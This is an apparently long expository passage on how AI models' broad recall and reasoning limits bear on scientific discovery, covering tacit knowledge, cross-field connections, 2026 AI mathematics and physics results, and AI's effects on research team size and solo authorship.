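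The failure comes partly from the way a model computes. To produce each token, a model passes its input through a fixed series of layers. To immediately answer "What element has atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", it must retrieve Tesla's age at death, 86, in one layer and the name of element 86, radon, in a later one. If it retrieves the age too late, no layers remain to look up the element. A model that reasons in writing can first write "86", which becomes part of its context. It then starts a new pass through the layers with the number already available and only has to retrieve the element's name.

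*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether four models could combine made-up facts they had been taught. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could usually combine two of them when they reasoned in writing, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance.

Larger models have since become better at combining facts that they learned in their original training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions like the one about Tesla and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-fact questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% right, and 60% when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the model more computation but no extra information. Its accuracy fell to 34% with three facts, and every model was at or near chance with four. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's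 results.

Size seems to matter even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu gave models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Models with 8 billion weights could not reliably do better than guessing unless they wrote out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, could follow two or three links between facts perfectly when it was given tables of all the relevant facts and shown the question several times.

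Current models normally reason in writing before they answer, so they can usually combine facts that a question names. But in research, often nobody knows which facts belong together. A model may have stored a result from chemistry and a puzzle from medicine but never connect them, because nothing in its context brings up both.

### What papers leave out

Even perfect recall of the literature would miss whatever scientists left out of it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied such omissions by following physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, at between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

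For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Several had tried to build one using only written sources, including unpublished reports, but he found nobody who had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Even a visit was often not enough. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run and gave up.

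The papers were inadequate for several reasons, none of which better recall would fix. Some authors withheld details to protect their lead. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. One laser's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that physicists then thought insignificant. The literature could also make a job look harder than it was. One laboratory struggled to machine electrodes to a precise mathematical curve, and may have lost six months and £2,000 as a result. Another shaped them roughly with a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

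Only part of this was tacit knowledge in the strict sense. The researchers could have written down the details they withheld, and anyone can now read about the transformer and the banister rail in Collins's paper. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that planned to follow it telephoned the authors first and changed the electrode material because of the call. Text can include more know-how than journals usually print, but readers may still need to ask questions.

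Collins's study covered one device and a few laboratories more than 50 years ago. Collins (2001) found a similar problem with measurements on sapphire, and attributes at least some of a delay in repeating them to missing tacit knowledge. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, finds that they too rely on skill, experience and judgement. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, argue that people can gain tacit knowledge, including the bodily skill needed to handle equipment, only through social interaction.

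Unpublished failures leave another gap. The group that gave up on its copy had learned that following the known design was not enough, but failures like this rarely lead to a paper. A model trained on the published record would learn mostly about successes and could become too confident that a method works. Search wouldn't help, because the failures were never published.

### Whether models keep what they learn

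AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can learn some of this by trial and error. An agent that writes software can run its code, see why it fails and try again within minutes. To build a laser the same way, it would need robotic equipment or a person willing to do the work and report the results, and each attempt would take much longer.

What an agent learns in use is normally not stored in its weights. When a long task fills the context window, many systems replace the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that this can lose details such as why an attempted fix failed, a kind of knowledge that papers also leave out. When GPT-6 Astra works on software, it can instead keep notes and search its earlier context windows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that access to files for saving notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance in the card game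 *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

An agent's notes can hold only what it manages to put into words. A human apprentice gets better at a technique by practising it, without having to describe it. The closest equivalent for a model is further training. Developers already train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, and this can build skills into the weights that no document describes. Models can therefore acquire something like tacit knowledge, at least where they can practise easily and often. But this training usually happens before release, and a deployed model doesn't get better at a laboratory's procedures just by working there.

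If a developer does train a skill into the weights, it spreads far more easily than it does among people, because every copy of the model gets it as soon as the developer distributes the new weights. By contrast, one of the TEA laser's inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and he said that demands for him to appear in person had halted development for the whole year.

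### Which memory limits change

Current models remove some limits of human memory, loosen others and replace a few with limits that people don't have.

| Human limit | Change | What applies to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading takes years | Removed | Training covers far more text than any career allows |
| Each person must learn afresh | Removed | Copies share one training run, though new knowledge requires more training |
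| People remember a small share of the literature | Loosened | Recall is good for common facts and poor for rare ones, which the model often has to look up |
| People can hold little text in mind at once | Loosened | The window holds about 94 articles, but reasoning about them is less reliable than finding passages |
| Memories fade over the years | Replaced | Weights don't fade, but training never stores many details, and unsaved context is lost |
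| Learning on the job is slow | Replaced | A deployed model can take in a document at once, but keeps it only in notes or files until further training |
| Tacit knowledge requires practice or contact | Mostly unchanged | Models can practise where trials are cheap, mainly in software |

A model with good search comes close to broad recall of published knowledge whenever something prompts it to look. It doesn't have this advantage with knowledge that nobody wrote down.

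## Whether broad recall produces discoveries across fields

Many new ideas combine old ones, so a researcher who knows more fields should be able to reach more new ideas. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas give 45 pairs, while 1,000 ideas give 499,500, which is 11,100 times as many.

Specialists can together know every idea and still miss most of the possible pairs. Suppose 100 specialists know ten ideas each, with no overlap. Their 1,000 ideas form 499,500 pairs, but each specialist can form only 45 alone, so working separately they cover 4,500, or less than 1%. To cover the rest, every specialist would have to work with every other, in 4,950 partnerships. Groups of three ideas are even harder to cover, because there are about 166 million of them and 97% combine ideas from three different specialists. A researcher who knew all 1,000 ideas could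 form any of these combinations alone.

In his 2026 talk, Jones compared research to walking down a hallway lined with closed doors. Most doors open onto broom closets, but a few lead to palaces, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Human experts mostly search the stretch of hallway they know, because they are much less sure what they will find further along. A model that has read the literature of every field isn't confined to one stretch.

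### Choosing among the combinations

Pairing two ideas is much easier than knowing whether the pair is worth pursuing. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 is valuable and that checking a pair takes a day. About 50 of the 499,500 pairs would be valuable, but one researcher would need about 2,000 years to check them all. If the researcher could reject 99% of the worthless pairs at a glance and keep all the valuable ones, about 5,000 pairs would remain. Those would still take 20 years to check, and 99 in 100 would be worthless.

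People use this kind of judgment all the time. Jones gives the example that nobody building a rocket looks for parts in the spice rack. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe research as a search through vast numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests. They think AI can greatly improve that search, but that human judgment will remain necessary where data are scarce, because it involves weighing context, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. This is an assumption of their model for roughly the next ten years, not a measured result.

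Fast checking can make up for poor judgment. If a computer could check one pair per second, it would finish all 499,500 in less than six days. Broad recall should therefore lead to discoveries sooner in mathematics, where software can check a proof, than in medicine, where a test may take years.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what became the classic example of a missed connection, two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set was about Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten until little blood gets through. Patients often also had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. The other set was about fish oil, which seemed to reduce all three problems. Swanson, who had trained as a physicist, suggested from the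 published papers alone, without running any experiments, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks. In the fish oil group, the median time before cold triggered an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, cold stopped triggering attacks in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not improve.

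The trial supports Swanson's idea only weakly. If fish oil did nothing, a result at least as favourable as 5 of 11 against 1 of 9 would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Swanson's next well-known proposal, in 1988, linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through 11 indirect connections. Of two trials published in 1996, one found that magnesium reduced attacks and the other found no benefit.

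Swanson showed that the literature can contain a plausible idea that nobody has noticed. But the idea was still an untested hypothesis, and other people had to spend years testing it. He also needed judgment to pick it out. He and Neil Smalheiser later built a program that listed terms shared by two sets of papers, but a person still had to decide which terms were meaningful.

### The missing connections

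If the literature contains unnoticed connections, a model that has read most of it should find some. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why this hadn't happened. Models had memorized an enormous amount, yet Patel knew of none that had made a new connection leading to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and so find a cure.

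The models may have recalled obscure papers too poorly, failed to connect two stored facts without a prompt, or proposed good ideas that nobody tested. Better models and more experiments could solve these problems. But if people had already found most of the valuable connections, even perfect recall would add little.

Patel's objection remained a good one for almost three years, until OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the disproof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

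### Number theory applied to geometry

That conjecture concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of better ones, whose advantage over the grid grows like a fixed power of n.

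An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture used ideas from one field to solve a problem in another. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues find that the argument relies crucially on ideas they trace to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, to Golod and Shafarevich, and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. These ideas come from algebraic number theory, which few people who study arrangements of points know well. The two fields already had some connection, since Erdős's own analysis of the grid counted the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* credits the model with a clever use of existing ideas, which is what matters for the question of broad recall, though the article doesn't consider the result a radical break from earlier progress.

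Alon and colleagues say only that these ideas can, in retrospect, be attributed to earlier mathematicians. The model may have recalled their papers or worked out similar ideas itself, and no one can tell which from the finished proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and at least two of them also combined distant subjects. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite technique replaces a geometric space with a more flexible object. It comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports that the technique and two papers built on it appear in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He had already used it in unexpected places, so he was well placed to recognise it, but OpenAI's model applied it to problems he hadn't solved.

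The October results also show that easy checking can make up for weak judgment about which problems to attempt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of everything it attempted. The proof-checking program Lean has verified complete proofs for 42% of the 372. OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs and repaired 14.

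A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. For that amount, the model could fail more than nine times in ten and still produce hundreds of results. Long searches therefore can't explain most of the results. They may explain the most celebrated one, a theorem restricting where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which OpenAI obtained by a different procedure. Its proof introduces a new way of sifting numbers and makes two existing methods compatible, so it combines ideas mainly from number theory.

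So Patel's objection no longer applies to mathematics, and people had evidently not found all the valuable connections there. The papers may also contain more than recombined ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the papers' "clever new ideas" could use them for many other things.

### Results from within a single field

Other famous results from the autumn depended less on joining distant fields. Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than when they are most sharply focused. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction.

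Mathematicians had connected those two subjects long before. As Guth recounts, Charles Fefferman used such a set around 1970 to answer a question in Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, and the same idea tied other open problems in that field to Kakeya sets. Human mathematicians had also proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, identifies a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation as the key to the new proof. Differential equations are commonly used to study waves. The model seems to have built something new in an area whose connections were already known, rather than bringing in a forgotten result from another field.

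In November, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming, which means finding the best choice under constraints such as limits on money or materials. The possible choices form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and the best one lies at a corner. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, walks from corner to corner along the edges. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that a shape with n faces in d dimensions never requires a walk of more than n − d edges. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape that requires 1.05(n − d). Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d always limits the length of the walk, and disagreed about the answer.

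OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest walk along the shape's edges. Even the shortest walk is sometimes too long, so no version of the simplex method can be fast on every problem. OpenAI's other result is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the size of the problem, not on how many digits its numbers have. That algorithm can't work just by walking along the edges of the original shape.

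Both questions come from the same field, and its experts had already pooled what they knew about one of them. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) recalls the polymath projects, in which mathematicians worked on problems together online. Kalai hosted one on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010. Combining the knowledge of many experts wasn't enough to settle it then, although volunteers could not give the problem as much time as a model can. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing time, the instructions it gave the model or how far people guided the work, so it is hard to say how much a long search contributed to the disproof.

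*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) also answers an old question within one field, whether an algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time without random choices. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. An algorithm takes linear time if its number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of links. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a linear time algorithm in 1995 that relied on random choices, and Bernard Chazelle published one in 2000 that made no random choices and came very close to linear time. In his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified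 those ideas.

That shows who had the ideas but not which fields they came from. But decades of work on the problem had already come within a tiny factor of the answer, which suggests the last step needed depth more than breadth. Another paper from the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), cites the new algorithm alongside older work on networks and acknowledges that two OpenAI models helped with some of its proofs. So models seem to be making quick progress on a cluster of related problems, as a very productive specialist might.

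### Breadth in physics

Theoretical physics gives the clearest evidence that one model can work in many specialties. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the relevant area could typically solve one in about a day or less. Experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. They ran each model once with web search and once without.

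| Model | Problems solved with web search (of 50) | Problems solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers with web search cost an average of $2.33 each. The graders initially marked several more of these answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. The differences between the columns are small and could be due to chance, which suggests that the models remember many specialised formulas without looking them up.

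Each problem falls within one specialty, however, and most require applying a known technique to a new case. The test shows that a model can do the work of many specialists, but not that it can connect their fields. Some errors also show recall without judgment. On a problem that required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, Gemini and GLM found the right formulas but used them without adapting them.

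Other tests give mixed results on how well models do physics. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models what would follow if the assumptions behind a published theory changed. Without tools, the models solved 19% to 74% of the problems. Tools helped four of them finish more problems, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained. Faulty answer keys may make some models look worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models scored close to the maximum on major physics tests once experts had corrected the grading.

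Chandra and colleagues know of no major breakthrough in theoretical physics led by an AI agent. They suspect that agents struggle to choose problems. A good physicist who finds a question too hard looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and in their experience current agents are poor at this. When they asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents focused on details that people would find dull. They acknowledge that these are impressions rather than measurements. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the standard theory of quarks exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Physicists had used that theory for half a century, so someone else had already chosen the problem.

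### Discoveries by narrow systems

Some of AI's best-known scientific successes didn't depend on broad recall. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was trained on known protein structures and sequences, not on material from unrelated fields such as economics or astronomy. Its advantage over people is that it can find patterns in far more proteins than anyone could study.

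GNoME, another DeepMind system, predicts which combinations of chemical elements form stable crystals. As Jones describes it, GNoME learned from the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. These proposals all fall within one area of research, and GNoME doesn't predict whether the materials are useful. In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the proposals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

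General models can also succeed by searching deeply within one field, extending a known method rather than combining fields. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

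### Whether AI makes research more ambitious

Tools like AlphaFold may also change which questions scientists study. The economist Joshua Gans regards AlphaFold as a tool that fills gaps between known results. His paper *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a drug whose effects are known at 10 and 50 milligrams. An AI tool could predict the effect of 30 milligrams but not of 100, which lies outside the known range.

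Gans imagines questions laid out along a line, with similar questions close together. A scientist picks a question at distance d beyond what is known, and the answer also helps people make decisions about the questions in between. Without AI, a discovery is worth

d − d²/(6q)

for distances up to 3q, where q is the most uncertainty people will accept before they stop acting on a prediction. The second term is the loss from having to guess about the questions in between. An AI tool removes that loss if the gap is no wider than its range, so the discovery is then worth d.

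Suppose q = 1 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the best distance is 3, which gives a value of 1.5. A tool with a range of 1 could offer a value of only 1, so scientists ignore it and still aim for 3. With a range of 2, they do better by aiming for 2, so they become less ambitious. With a range of 4, they aim for 4, which is more ambitious than without AI.

In Gans's model, moderately good AI can make research more cautious, while very good AI makes it bolder. The cautious phase disappears if research is expensive enough. Gans doesn't consider the caution a loss, because AI makes the nearer discovery more useful. But his model assumes that AI only fills gaps and that it serves people who apply research. These assumptions fit AlphaFold better than the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026, which answered questions nobody had been able to answer.

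In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) argues that language models have learned what scientists have written but have little grounding in the physical world, while systems like AlphaFold have learned their own data but are cut off from other fields. She proposes combining their strengths by training models on measurements and simulations from many sciences, so that training on one science improves their work in another. This would go beyond broad recall of published knowledge, since most scientific data never appear in papers.

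Ho leads Polymathic AI, a group that builds models that learn from more than one field. Her main test compares two models that have used the same amount of computing, one trained only on the target field and the other trained on a different field first. In early experiments, models that first learned from biological fluids or ocean simulations did better on other flows, such as those in aerodynamics and astrophysics. Ho acknowledges that nobody has a good measure of how much knowledge passes between disciplines. The fields in these experiments were also similar, because water, air and many gases in space obey closely related equations. A harder test would be whether training on galaxies helps a model predict how genes behave.

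## What happens to teams when AI does part of the work

A team pools expertise and also supplies working hours, access to equipment, checks for errors and independent views. AI could take over some of these functions without affecting the others. Author lists give some evidence of which functions AI has taken over so far, because researchers who no longer need a colleague can publish without one.

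### Solo papers stop declining

Matsui, who works at Kobe University in Japan, studied papers with a single author, whose share had been falling for decades. He used 126 million journal and conference papers in 26 fields from OpenAlex, a free index of research. For each field, he fitted a straight line to the share of solo papers from 2018 to 2021 and another to the share from 2022 to 2025. He then subtracted the earlier slope from the later one:

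Δβ = β(2022–25) − β(2018–21).

In 23 of the 26 fields, the decline slowed, stopped or reversed around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Field | Change in the yearly trend of the solo share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Engineering | +2.5 |
| Business and management | +1.9 |
| Computer science, mathematics, psychology, decision sciences | about +1.7 |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.0 |
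| Chemistry | −0.1 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.5 |

The share of papers with a single author rose after 2022 in only 11 fields. Across all fields, it fell by 7.2 percentage points between 2018 and 2022 and by less than one point over the next three years, so solo authorship has mostly stopped declining but has not recovered.

The order of the fields fits the idea that AI is doing some of the work of co-authors. In computer science and psychology, much of that work is writing, programming and statistics, which AI models do well. In chemistry, co-authors also run reactions and operate instruments. Scholars in the arts and humanities already wrote mostly alone, so they had few co-authors to replace.

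The timing fits less well, because the decline in the solo share stopped in 2023, yet researchers had written many of the papers published early that year before ChatGPT existed. When Matsui left out the months from November 2022 to June 2023, his estimate for all fields fell only from 1.72 to 1.38 points a year, but it was no longer clearly different from zero. The end of pandemic publishing, with its large teams, may also have raised the solo share, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern, because mathematics had one of the larger changes without a dip during the pandemic.

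The change was largest in engineering, where the mix of papers shifted but individual engineers became no more likely to publish alone. Suppose established journals publish 900 papers a year, of which 10% have one author, and newer journals publish 100, of which 40% do. The overall solo share is 13%. If the newer journals grow to 300 papers, it rises to 17.5%, although nobody has changed how they work. When Matsui kept only journals and conferences that OpenAlex had covered every year from 2018 to 2024, the change in engineering fell from 2.5 percentage points to 0.65. Across all fields, it fell from 1.72 to 0.75, so the changing mix seems to account for about half of the overall effect.

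The other half looks more like a change in behaviour. Matsui also estimated the chance that an active author publishes a solo paper in a given year, adjusting for field, seniority, citations and output. That chance had been falling too, but its yearly trend rose by 0.5 points after 2022. The trend rose by 0.8 points among people who had never published alone or had not done so in their last 14 active years. The rise was clear among computer scientists but close to zero in some of the data for mathematicians, so the case for mathematics is weaker than it appears in the table.

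Some of the new solo papers may not be worth much, but Matsui didn't measure their quality. The change was greatest among people with five or fewer publications, especially in preprints, which appear without peer review. AI may have helped these people finish real research, or it may have helped paper mills, which produce worthless articles for sale.

### Labour or missing expertise

Matsui tested whether AI was supplying knowledge that researchers lacked. If it was, people writing alone should have been able to write on as wide a range of subjects as those writing with colleagues, or to move into new subjects. Matsui used a model that turns each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. The average distance between two papers by the same person was 0.089 for solo papers and 0.115 for joint ones, so people writing alone covered a range about 23% narrower.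 They also stayed as close to their earlier joint work as people who were still writing with others did to theirs.

The comparison of ranges includes only papers from 2022 or later, so it can't show that solo work has become narrower. Solo papers may always have covered fewer subjects, because co-authors bring subjects of their own. But AI evidently hasn't enabled solo authors to match the range of teams, which suggests that it has replaced co-authors' labour more than their expertise.

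The two are hard to separate completely. A biologist who can't program may use AI to write the code for an analysis, and so gain a skill without changing subject. Solo papers did shift towards computational topics after 2022, though only by 0.04 of a standard deviation. Matsui's own paper is also solo and computational. He analysed a database of more than 300 million works, and used two Claude models to help write and debug his code and to revise his text.

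AI's help with writing probably doesn't explain the change by itself. Matsui estimated how much of the text in preprints showed signs of AI editing. In all five fields he examined outside biology, joint papers had a larger share of such text than solo papers, by 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points. In biology, solo papers had the larger share, but he had only about 300 of them.

### Fewer juniors on each team

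AI has affected teams since before chatbots existed. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to search for AI-assisted work in 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and common AI methods included statistical classifiers and neural networks that recognise images.

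Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Part of this gap may come from the way the groups form. If every paper had a 5% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, someone with three papers would have a 14% chance of having used AI at least once, and someone with 30 papers would have a 79% chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be more common among AI users even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists whose early careers were similar, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but they don't claim to have identified a causal effect.

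AI users also led their first project after an average of 7.3 years instead of 8.7. This would partly offset the long rise in the age at which scientists start their own work, but it may have more to do with smaller teams than with faster learning. Papers that used AI had 5.6 authors on average, compared with 6.9 for other papers. If each paper has one leader, members of smaller teams have a better chance of leading.

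Most of the missing authors were juniors, people who had not yet led a project. Their number fell from 2.89 per paper to 1.99, while that of established scientists fell only from 4.01 to 3.58. Juniors often do the routine analysis that software can take over, but they also learn from it. Matsui worries that senior researchers who give this work to AI will weaken the training that juniors get through collaboration. AI could therefore help some people lead projects sooner but leave others with fewer chances to learn how.

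### Why the studies disagree about team size

Two more studies link AI to smaller teams. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, examined 144,930 articles from the *PLOS* and *Nature* families of journals. They estimated how much of each text AI had altered, then paired articles showing strong signs of AI writing with similar articles showing weaker signs. *This Time Is Different* (2026) searched titles and abstracts for AI terms and compared papers that mentioned ready-made tools such as ChatGPT with those that mentioned the underlying algorithms.

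| Study | Comparison group (authors per paper) | AI group (authors per paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 6.90, no AI methods | 5.57, AI methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6.39, weaker signs of AI writing | 6.13, strong signs of AI writing |
| *This Time Is Different* | 4.32, generative AI algorithms | 3.05, generative AI tools |

These figures measure different things. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of only 4%, and the causation may be reversed, with small teams using AI because they have nobody else to edit the text. The difference was not statistically significant in the *Nature* journals, but it was about the same size there as in the *PLOS* journals, which supplied more than seven times as many pairs. The study also left out solo papers, so it couldn't detect the change that Matsui found.

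The choice of papers probably explains part of the large gap in *This Time Is Different*. A search for "ChatGPT" finds research carried out with chatbots, but also essays about chatbots in the classroom, which one person can easily write. Social scientists, who tend to work in smaller teams, also use the tools more than the algorithms. But one result suggests that AI can replace expertise. Only 19.8% of the papers on tools had a co-author from computer science, compared with 37.6% of the papers on algorithms. Researchers can apparently use AI without an AI specialist once a company has packaged it well. The expertise they no longer need is mostly in running AI, so this doesn't contradict Matsui's finding that solo authors stay near their old subjects.

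*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* found no shift towards smaller teams in a sample of 500 articles a year from each of six fields. Teams grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022, and changes in team size after 2022 did not differ between subfields that had used more AI before 2019 and those that had used less.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The average number of authors can rise even while solo papers become more common. Suppose one paper in ten has a single author and the other nine have five each, for an average of 4.6. If two papers now have one author, seven have five and one has 20, the solo share has doubled and the average has risen to 5.7. The samples are also too small to detect a change like the one Matsui found. If 20% of papers have one author, a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, while Matsui estimated a change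 of 0.75 points a year for continuously covered journals and conferences. And a subfield's earlier use of AI poorly predicts who benefits from ChatGPT, since a historian can use it as easily as an engineer.

Other evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite Ben-Zion and colleagues, who found that teams shrank among non-native English-speaking authors after ChatGPT's release, and Hosseinioun and colleagues, who found that resources connected with AI were moving towards larger teams. AI may well reduce the number of people needed for a simple project while encouraging other researchers to attempt larger ones.

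### Different kinds of narrowing

The studies also seem to agree that research has narrowed, but they mean different things by it. Matsui measured the range of one person's papers. Hao and colleagues measured how widely a whole batch of papers spreads. They turned each paper i into a point pᵢ, found the centre c of the batch, and defined its extent as the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

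extent = max |pᵢ − c|.

By this measure, papers that used AI covered 4.63% less ground than papers that did not. Fewer than one paper in 100 used AI, so this figure does not describe science as a whole. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, where many of them work on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

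That explanation fits older AI methods, which usually need a large dataset for each new problem. It fits language models less well, because they can suggest ideas about a subject with hardly any data. Hao and colleagues see the same narrowing in evidence from the period since ChatGPT, but they call that evidence preliminary.

*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* examined the range of subjects within individual papers. Between 2010 and 2022, the topics that OpenAlex assigned to a typical paper became slightly closer together, by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend began long before ChatGPT, and after 2022 it was no stronger in subfields with more AI. The works that papers cited stayed about as varied in subject, or became slightly more varied. Researchers seem to draw on a wide range of knowledge to answer narrow questions, as Jones's theory would predict for specialists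 working in teams.

The same study found some sign that individual researchers now work on a wider range of topics. The variety of topics in established researchers' recent work was 0.033 higher in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014. But when the study compared each person's last ten papers instead of their last five years of work, the increase was about half as large and no longer clearly different from zero. People who publish more in five years will touch on more topics. Nobody has yet shown that AI makes individual scientists much broader.

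### How AI agents divide up research

AI agents can also work in teams of their own. R&D World reports that in Claude Science, Anthropic's software for scientists, a coordinating agent starts specialist agents for individual tasks, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the user gets the results. The system comes with more than 60 scientific databases and connections to other software. Anthropic says a laboratory can save its own sequence of analysis steps as a skill, which later sessions can use. This gives new agents some of what an experienced colleague would teach a newcomer.

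Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), has a more elaborate division of labour. A supervisor agent assigns tasks. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs. Other agents group near-duplicates, improve the leading ideas and summarise recurring criticisms. The agents share a common memory, and the summary is added to their instructions for the next round.

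The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another wins about 76% of their matches. But Gemini 2.0 both proposed the hypotheses and judges the matches. A high rating means that the model consistently prefers an idea, and only an experiment can show whether the idea is right.

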